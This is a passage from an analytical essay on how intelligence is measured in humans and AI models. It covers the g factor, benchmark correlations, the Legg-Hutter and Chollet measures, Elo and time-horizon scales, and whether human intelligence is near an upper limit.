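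Psychologists measure the strength of such a factor by looking for the one weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In human data it typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The number depends on how many tests there are. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is

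(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

A single total can capture 55 per cent of the variance in ten tests if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Even with five uncorrelated tests, it can capture 20 per cent, because it can always capture at least as much variance as one test contributes.

A correlation of 0.5 leaves plenty of exceptions. If scores follow the usual bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the better vocabulary will be better at arithmetic about two times in three. But the correlation makes it much more common for one person to beat another at everything. On four tests, this happens for two pairs of people in five, compared with one in eight if the abilities were independent. On twenty tests, it happens for nearly one pair in ten, compared with one in 500,000. So intelligence can have many dimensions, as Kelly believes, and still allow many clear rankings.

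The correlations do not show that *g* is a single thing in the mind. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, which is a pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, which would be a cause of that pattern. Other causes could produce the same scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. Abilities may also help each other grow, as when reading builds a vocabulary that makes reading easier. On these accounts *g* is like a cost-of-living index, which summarises thousands of prices but doesn't set any of them. This matters for superintelligence because an engineer might be able to improve every ability at once by increasing *g* if it is a cause, but not if it only summarises the scores.

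The *g* factor also does not automatically carry over to other kinds of mind. As Hernández-Orallo stresses, a correlation is specific to both the set of tests and the population tested, so a language model that does well on an IQ test may lack abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis with AI models in place of people, using the models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. Most who do this find a strong general factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance in scores, although up to three components are larger than chance would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds that a single factor fits, but it leaves some correlations unexplained.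 For example, models that do well on a test of common sense do slightly worse than expected on a test of avoiding popular falsehoods.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two older analyses. One found three factors in 29 models (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning), and the other found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. These results differ less than they appear to, because comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51. The number of factors found also depends on the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the *ADELE technical blog* notes that machines may need a different range.

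Krakauer reports the highest figure. The first factor explains 90 per cent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Part of this is because later models generally do better than earlier ones on all the benchmarks. When he removes the trend over time, the share falls to 77 per cent, which is still above the usual range for humans. But five benchmarks is a small set, and they all test knowledge, mathematics or programming.

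Krakauer also finds that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among those released in the next six months, and 64 per cent among later models. He attributes the fall to models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. However, the last figure is based on only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. The tests may also be responsible, because when nearly every model scores close to full marks, the remaining differences are small and partly luck, so correlations shrink whether or not the models have specialised.

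Krakauer sees further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he subtracts the general factor. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is very weak evidence, because his general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally. Each model's remaining scores must therefore add up to about zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of correlations is more informative, because the subtraction does not determine which benchmarks remain positively correlated. Hard mathematics is still correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic with programming.

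Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines about 40 benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that the benchmarks rank models similarly. In its *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. It is nearly as high between different subjects (0.68) as within one (0.79), though Epoch warns that comparing models from different years raises these figures. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first factor captures about half the variance. This is not directly comparable with Krakauer's 90 per cent, because Epoch used many more tests, and the first factor's share falls as tests are added unless they agree perfectly.

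Epoch's second factor is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score highly on it are good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The factor is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers work on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger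 evidence.

This is close to Hanson's question of whether competence has to come area by area. If it does, progress costs more but can still be broad, because a company can pay to improve a system in every area. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it could therefore exist without any general ability behind it.

### Whether abler systems are more general

Spearman also noticed that the general factor was weaker among abler people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal-ability group. Psychologists call this Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns, but it concerns how closely abilities go together, not how much a gain in ability achieves. They still dispute the effect. Abler groups often differ less among themselves, which lowers correlations, and in one experiment the effect vanished when the abler group got harder problems.

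Hernández-Orallo looked for the same effect in machines. He calls a system general if it has similar success across a wide range of tasks, so a program that fails at everything counts as perfectly general. He studied programs from a 2015 video-game competition and very simple programs acting in artificial worlds. More capable programs did not show weaker correlations, nor did they clearly show stronger ones. These programs have little in common with today's language models, so the result mainly shows that machines need not follow Spearman's pattern.

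A strong general factor can also coexist with odd failures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single factor across ten benchmarks in 156 models, then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on patients. In one test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid needlessly searching the same box twice. People mostly lose points by forgetting, but several models scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures even though they had a full record of their moves. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone in one condition and 0.989 when it also had a text description.

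Comparing models only with other models hides this kind of unevenness. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyzes people and models together. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single index can fit both. On four scales instead of one, the best models at the end of August 2026 were above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge, but below individual experts on the puzzles.

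People and models were then like A and C in the table, each ahead at something. If the trends continue in a straight line, the best models will pass the top human groups on the puzzles and on long computer tasks by mid-2028, and people and models will be more like A and B. These dates are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and had to assume, for example, that newer models tend to improve on older ones. Even with such assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

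### Realists, pluralists and strange intelligence

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces disagreements about what AI systems' scores mean to two views that researchers seldom state openly. Realists believe that one universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists believe that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own context, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless. When larger models improve on many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see only better performance on particular benchmarks.

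The pluralists' best examples come from animals. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This works well on open ground and would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a route, by different means. A pluralist would reply that "finding a route" is our description, and that the ant has a different problem because it is a different creature.

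That reply is much less convincing for AI. Developers build these systems to do our tasks, and a person and a program that sit the same mathematics exam have to answer the same questions. Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A partial order avoids both extremes, because it lets us compare performance task by task without assuming that a single process produces it.

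Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take a view closer to the pluralists'. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Anyone who wants to measure it with a single number has to list the kinds of task and decide how much each one counts. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally reasonable formula would give a very different score.

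They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one test doesn't show that a system is broadly capable. This is sensible, but many different failures would together be evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

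Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over machines for as long as machines are built differently from brains. They consider a true superintelligence much less likely than a system with both extraordinary strengths and real weaknesses. But a different design doesn't guarantee that people will keep an advantage. A calculator works nothing like a brain, and nobody is better than a calculator at long division. Horses do still cope better than cars with rough ground, so a different design sometimes leaves the older one with an advantage, and we have to find out task by task whether people will keep one over AI.

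Some of the people most worried about superintelligence accept that intelligence is not one quantity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, address the question on the book's website in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* Their answer is "No. But there are levels AI hasn't reached." They write that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people far outstrip chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and us.

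The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to Kelly, since humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even without an agreed scale of intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a comparable gap above us is possible, because chimpanzees could be far below us whether or not we are near the top of what is possible.

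## Whether intelligence can be given a number

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people could open between us and machines. Comparing these gaps requires a way to measure them. Researchers have proposed formulas for scoring the intelligence of any agent, human or machine, but two of the best known measure very different things. One adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate, and the other measures how efficiently an agent turns what it knows into new skills.

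### Rewards across all environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat every goal as a game in which, each turn, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

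The agent's score is a sum over all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

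Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight to reward agents that expect simple patterns. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
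|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.575 and B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55. B does better in two of the three environments, but A is slightly ahead because it does better in the simplest one.

Surprisingly, this weighting gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A trivial program that records which actions led to rewards, and mostly repeats the best ones, would score higher. Legg and Hutter are not sure that people would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a related criticism, that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or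 less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

No agent can score above 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. AIXI gets the top score. It is an imaginary agent that considers every possible environment, judges how likely each one is from its simplicity and from what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that ordinary programs can get as close to its score as we like, for instance by storing a list of AIXI's moves long enough that later rewards hardly matter.

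Universal intelligence has a ceiling because Legg and Hutter built one into the sum, so we can't infer from it that real machines will level off. A change of scale would remove this ceiling, as it would remove Walsh's. For example, we could score each program by 1 divided by the difference between its score and AIXI's.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so complexity is always relative to some "reference machine", which is roughly a choice of programming language. This matters little for complexity itself, because programs can be translated from one language to another, and switching languages therefore changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, complexity is an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

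In the three-environment example, B would outscore A by about 0.66 to 0.31 in a language where the environments had complexities of 3, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of language. Whatever move AIXI makes first, there is an environment in which that move leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other move leads to a reward of 1 for ever. In some languages, this environment is so easy to describe that it gets nearly all the weight. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1. With another choice of language, an agent that does nothing can get almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

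They also call these reference machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in practice. But nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines can simulate each other, but the method gave no answer. We could insist on a language that translates easily into some standard language, but then we would have to choose the standard. Under most languages that people use, a good general learner would probably score higher than Deep Blue, but we have much less reason to trust the size of the gap.

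Leike and Hutter prove another result that bears on partial orders, which rank one agent above another only if the first is at least as good at everything. If we include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent ranks above any other. Whenever two agents behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice at the point where they differ, and another that rewards the second's. So we can say that a machine is better than people at everything only after deciding which environments matter.

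Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) objects that the measure also needs someone to decide from outside what counts as a reward, and proposes an alternative meant to avoid this.

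### Skill for a given amount of information

A program that looked up AIXI's moves in a stored list would have very high universal intelligence, though it would never learn anything. The measure proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) would give it a very low score. Chollet argues that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn it and can use the same ability to learn other things, but a chess program may have no such ability.

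Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In slightly simplified notation, its intelligence is the average, over a chosen set of tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only successful curricula, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task loses marks.
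- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out, given what it knew at the start and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's built-in knowledge already supplies.
- *E* is experience, the amount of new and relevant information the system receives during training. Chollet measures it relative to the length of the solution.

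Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a program must label numbers as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right label is true. To label −0.1 correctly, the program would have to prepare for more than the training examples strictly required.

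Suppose two systems always learn the same task to the same level, and for both ω × θ is 1, *GD* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.8 and the second needs 1.8, they score 0.6 and 0.3. The first is twice as intelligent in Chollet's sense, although the two are equally good at the task. This measure probably has a ceiling too, since no learner can get more out of its information than the information contains.

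Someone has to choose which tasks the measure covers and how much each is worth, and Chollet calls these values subjective. For human-like intelligence, he would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. Stating these choices openly is more honest than hiding them in a reference machine, but two researchers who value tasks differently can rank the same systems differently.

The measure is also awkward for questions about superintelligence. Chollet says that a fair comparison needs a level of skill that both systems can reach, because it is meaningless to compare the efficiency of learners that reach very different levels. If a machine can do something that no person could learn to do, no such level exists for that task. And a machine that learned slowly, from far more text than anyone could read, might score below a person while outperforming people at nearly everything. It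 would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and a rival company or army would care about what it could do, not how much data it had used.

### How far ahead is the better player?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that even if everyone agreed on what to measure and on which systems are more intelligent, we would still not know how much more intelligent they are. A ranking is an ordinal scale, so many different sets of numbers are consistent with it.

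His example is chess. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and each 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Strictly, the odds are the ratio of points the two players can expect, with one point for a win and half for a draw. Against an opponent rated 2800, three players would do as follows:

| Rating | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
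| 2800 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3200 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3600 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If a chess program reaches these ratings in three successive years, the shape of its progress depends on which column is used to measure it. Its rating rises linearly, while its odds grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each year. Its expected score levels off, rising 41 percentage points in the first year and 8 in the second, with at most 1 left to gain.

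Ord points out that papers often contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere. The progress is linear in Elo ratings, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The papers could equally have measured strength and called the progress exponential. Taking a logarithm can even turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. For example, a score that grows as the tenth power of time rises faster and faster, while its logarithm rises more and more slowly.

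Elo ratings can be tested against game results, so they aren't arbitrary. If one player is favored 10 to 1 over a second, and the second is favored 10 to 1 over a third, then the first should be favored 100 to 1 over the third, and we can check this by having them play. But the games can't show whether to call the first player's lead over the third 800 points or a factor of a hundred, because both predict the same results.

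### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly involving software, and then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the time a person needs to the model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

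Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can meaningfully be called twice as long as another, but a doubling need not be the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

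The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimates of the time horizon fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 for one version and 3.6 for the other, although the models had not changed.

An error that changes every horizon by the same factor does less damage, because the horizon still doubles just as often. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling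 time. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Ord argues that time horizons could become infinite without the model becoming infinitely intelligent, or even as intelligent as a person. He compares them to an engineering measure, the average time between failures. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails once every 10 tasks on average. At 99 per cent it fails once every 100 tasks, and at 99.9 per cent once every 1,000. At 100 per cent the time between failures is infinite, but this means only that the system has stopped failing.

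Similarly, a model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task METR tests, at any length, with perfect reliability. That would be a remarkable achievement, but the model might still be unable to learn continually, learn from few examples or think creatively, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord borrows a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it disappears in different coordinates.

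A more practical problem arises much earlier, when models become too good for the available tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* is about how well an OpenAI model does when it can't write out its reasoning before answering. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the usual curve no longer fitted well. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks.

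METR has faced the same difficulty. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A model may handle many hours of programming and still fail at a much shorter task that needs judgement, so an hour of human work is not a uniform unit.

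Naam makes the same complaint about real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Tests need tasks with clear right answers, but jobs are messier, and he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Four months is a short period, and these findings are better evidence of how quickly benchmark results carry over to real work than of any limit on intelligence.

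### Index points and compression

The Epoch Capabilities Index resembles an Elo rating with benchmarks in place of opponents. The further a model's score is above a benchmark's difficulty, the more of the benchmark's problems the model should solve. The scale's zero and the size of a point are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius. We can say that one model gained twice as many points as another, but a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

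METR used Anthropic's version of this index when it investigated the company. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR took this to suggest that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year.

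That conclusion assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If the later points were worth half as much, there would be no acceleration, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility. The assumption has some basis, since on a given benchmark each point should multiply a model's odds of solving a problem by the same factor. But a company that wants to know how much more useful its models have become may not care about odds.

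Hector Zenil of King's College London has tried to test intelligence without using human tasks. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes his team's test, SuperARC, which is named after Chollet's ARC puzzles. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil explains that it tests whether a system can find a short description of some data and use it to predict what comes next. The tasks include predicting and generating short sequences, and working backwards from data to what could have produced it. Zenil regards science as compression too, meaning the search for short descriptions of data. For example, astronomers collected the positions of the planets, which had looked irregular, and then found a few rules that accounted for them.

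Zenil found that some newer language models did worse on the test than the models they replaced. He thinks developers have been optimising their models for tests based on human abilities, which makes the models look intelligent without improving the deeper ability to compress and predict.

His result shows that a ranking of models can reverse when the test changes, since newer models usually beat older ones on ordinary benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the newer models are less intelligent. In the same interview, Zenil acknowledges that recent systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, though he attributes part of their success to the logical tools now attached to language models. A test that ranks systems in the opposite order from their achievements in mathematics may measure something real, but not what most people want to know when they ask how capable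 AI has become.

SuperARC also has a ceiling by definition, because Zenil calls a system superintelligent if it is "flawless" at finding the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. A machine that far surpassed every human scientist but occasionally missed a pattern would easily meet Bostrom's standard but fail Zenil's.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

If we replace a test's scores with other numbers in the same order, only some claims based on the scores stay true. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Elo ratings and odds are similar in this sense, but expected score is not similar to either, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent however high the rating goes.

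| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model B is ahead of model A | Yes |
| One company took half as long as another to get from A's level to B's | Yes |
| Scores can rise without limit | Yes, if the two measures are similar |
| Scores would become infinite by a certain date | Yes, if the two measures are similar |
| Progress this year was twice as fast as last year | Only if we just move the zero or change the size of the unit |
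| B is twice as capable as A | Only if we just change the size of the unit |
| Progress is exponential | Not in general |
| Intelligence has diminishing returns | Not in general |

Stretching the scale doesn't change the comparison of two companies, because both start and finish at the same levels and only the dates matter. Many useful claims are of this kind, such as how many months one developer is behind another. METR's figure of 1.9 can change, because it compares Anthropic's progress over one part of the index with its progress over another.

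Ord is interested in infinite scores because he studies mathematical models of self-improving AI, in which capability can rise to infinity by a fixed date. Switching between two similar measures of capability does not change whether this happens in a model, but it can change whether growth is faster than exponential, since a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not.

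The last row matters most for the dispute about diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computing power added 400 points to a chess program's rating. Computing power would then have sharply diminishing returns when measured by rating, but not when measured by odds, since ten times the computing power would give ten times the odds. Both descriptions would be correct, so the claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is incomplete unless it specifies the units.

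### Using results as the scale

An obvious solution is to use units that people already care about, such as games won, time saved or money earned. These are cardinal scales, and we can argue about how much each gain is worth without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

But the answer then depends on which result we choose. For the three chess players in the table, each further 400 points adds less to the expected score in a single game. If a prize instead requires beating an opponent rated 2800 ten times in a row, and we ignore draws, the chances of winning it are about 0.1 per cent for the player rated 2800, 39 per cent for the 3200 player and 91 per cent for the 3600 player, so the second 400 points add more than the first. If the prize requires a hundred wins in a row, the first 400 points add almost nothing, leaving a chance of less than one in ten thousand, and the next 400 raise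 it to 37 per cent.

Some real work is like the single game and some is like the streak. An assistant that suggests restaurants is nearly as useful at 99 per cent accuracy as at 99.9 per cent. A program that has to carry out a thousand steps without a mistake will almost always fail at 99 per cent accuracy per step, but will succeed more than a third of the time at 99.9 per cent. Evidence that accuracy has levelled off is therefore not enough to show that the benefits of accuracy have levelled off too.

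Time saved can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both figures could be accurate, because the first comes from people's guesses about their own work and covers only those using the newest model, while the second describes the whole company over a year. Someone could cite the first to argue that AI has a large effect on research, or the second to argue that the effect is small.

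Money lets us compare very different kinds of work, but prices depend on much besides capability. If a program translates documents perfectly and a hundred companies sell copies of it, the price of a translation may fall almost to nothing. The program's earnings would then collapse, even though it would translate as well as before.

To find out whether intelligence has diminishing returns, we have to measure it separately from its results. If we defined a system's intelligence as the amount of money it can earn, each equal step in intelligence would earn the same extra amount, so diminishing returns would be impossible by definition.

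## Whether intelligence has an upper limit near the human level

Chollet measures intelligence by how much skill a system gains from the information it receives. In March 2026 he argued, in posts that Noahpinion quotes, that this ratio has a maximum and that clever people are not far below it. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and objected to treating it as something like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder", and more polishing hardly changes a ball that is already nearly round.

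Chollet grants that individuals are still some distance from optimal intelligence, and that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. His argument therefore depends on whether an optimum exists, whether capable people are near it, and whether tools can make up most of the remaining difference.

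### How near the optimum people are

The existence of an optimum is the safest part, since no learner can get more out of data than the data contain. Someone who has seen a coin land heads seven times in ten can't know its exact bias, however clever they are. (Legg and Hutter's measure also has a maximum, because they built one in.)

But people may be close to the maximum or far below it. A perfect learner would do only 11 per cent better than people if they turn information into skill at 90 per cent of the best possible rate, but a hundred times better if they do it at 1 per cent of that rate. Steam engines in 1800 also had a maximum efficiency, but they turned only a few per cent of the coal's energy into work, so engineers had plenty left to improve.

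Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, disputes most of Chollet's argument but accepts that people are close to the optimum at learning from few examples. He points out that people solve about 85 per cent of Chollet's ARC puzzles, and that AI systems did much worse with far more data. The comparison of scores is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original puzzles. People probably do still learn from less data, since a child hears perhaps a hundred million words while growing up and large language models train on trillions. But learning more efficiently than language models doesn't show that people are close to the optimum.

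Some of our efficiency also comes from knowledge we are born with. Natural selection gave people a good deal of it, such as a readiness to see the world as made of solid objects. Chollet's formula lowers a learner's score for this knowledge.

Towell treats Solomonoff induction as the optimum. This is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so nobody can measure how far below it people are. Chollet's claim that people are close to the optimum may be right, but it is a guess.

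A year earlier, Smith had made the narrower suggestion that people might be near the maximum at a few skills, such as finding patterns in sparse data and using them to make judgements. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao sounds like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to have lunch. AI might pass Tao at mathematics and never get much better than a thoughtful person at choosing restaurants. That is plausible, because most reasonable choices of lunch are nearly as good as the best one. But the argument is about the room for improvement in particular tasks, and it doesn't limit what a machine could do in mathematics.

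### What tools can supply

The claim about tools is the weakest part of Chollet's argument. Suppose tools do nine-tenths of a job instantly and a person does the last tenth at human speed. The job then takes a tenth of the time, and faster tools can't shorten it further, but a machine that also does the last tenth doesn't have that limit.

Towell makes a similar point about memory. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but can think about only seven or so at once, though many psychologists now say nearer four. There are almost 21 million ways to pick three variables out of 500, so considering one group of three every second, without sleeping, would take eight months. Towell concludes that people can't see patterns that involve many variables.

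This goes too far, because people can understand some patterns that involve more items than they can hold in mind at once. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an even number of eight switches are up. If you see any seven of them and the eighth is set at random, you can't predict the lamp better than chance. But anyone who can count can understand the rule and check it one switch at a time. Discovering the rule is hard when the eight switches are hidden among 500. A small working memory makes such patterns slow to find, and some would take so long that nobody would ever find them.

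Towell's real-world example is AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The shape depends on how many small parts affect one another, and researchers had worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and use. But if "tools" includes AI systems that solve problems people can't, then his claim sets no limit on what machines can do and means only that people may share the benefits.

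Chollet also suggests that groups of people with ordinary computers can come close to AI's ability in science. Smith replies on Noahpinion that each member of a group has to notice a pattern and then explain it to the others. Some patterns may be too diffuse for people to notice or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human language with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently, although nobody can say exactly how they do it. Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws" and thinks there may be more of them, perhaps in economics or in the behaviour of plasma. Language is a good example, but it doesn't show how common cloud laws are.

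Even if people are close to the best possible ratio, a machine could still be a superintelligence of Bostrom's speed kind.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes an argument that relies on tools even more than Chollet's does. He thinks people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any mind can understand. If so, AI might be faster than us and remember more, but the gap between it and us could not be like the gap between us and ants.

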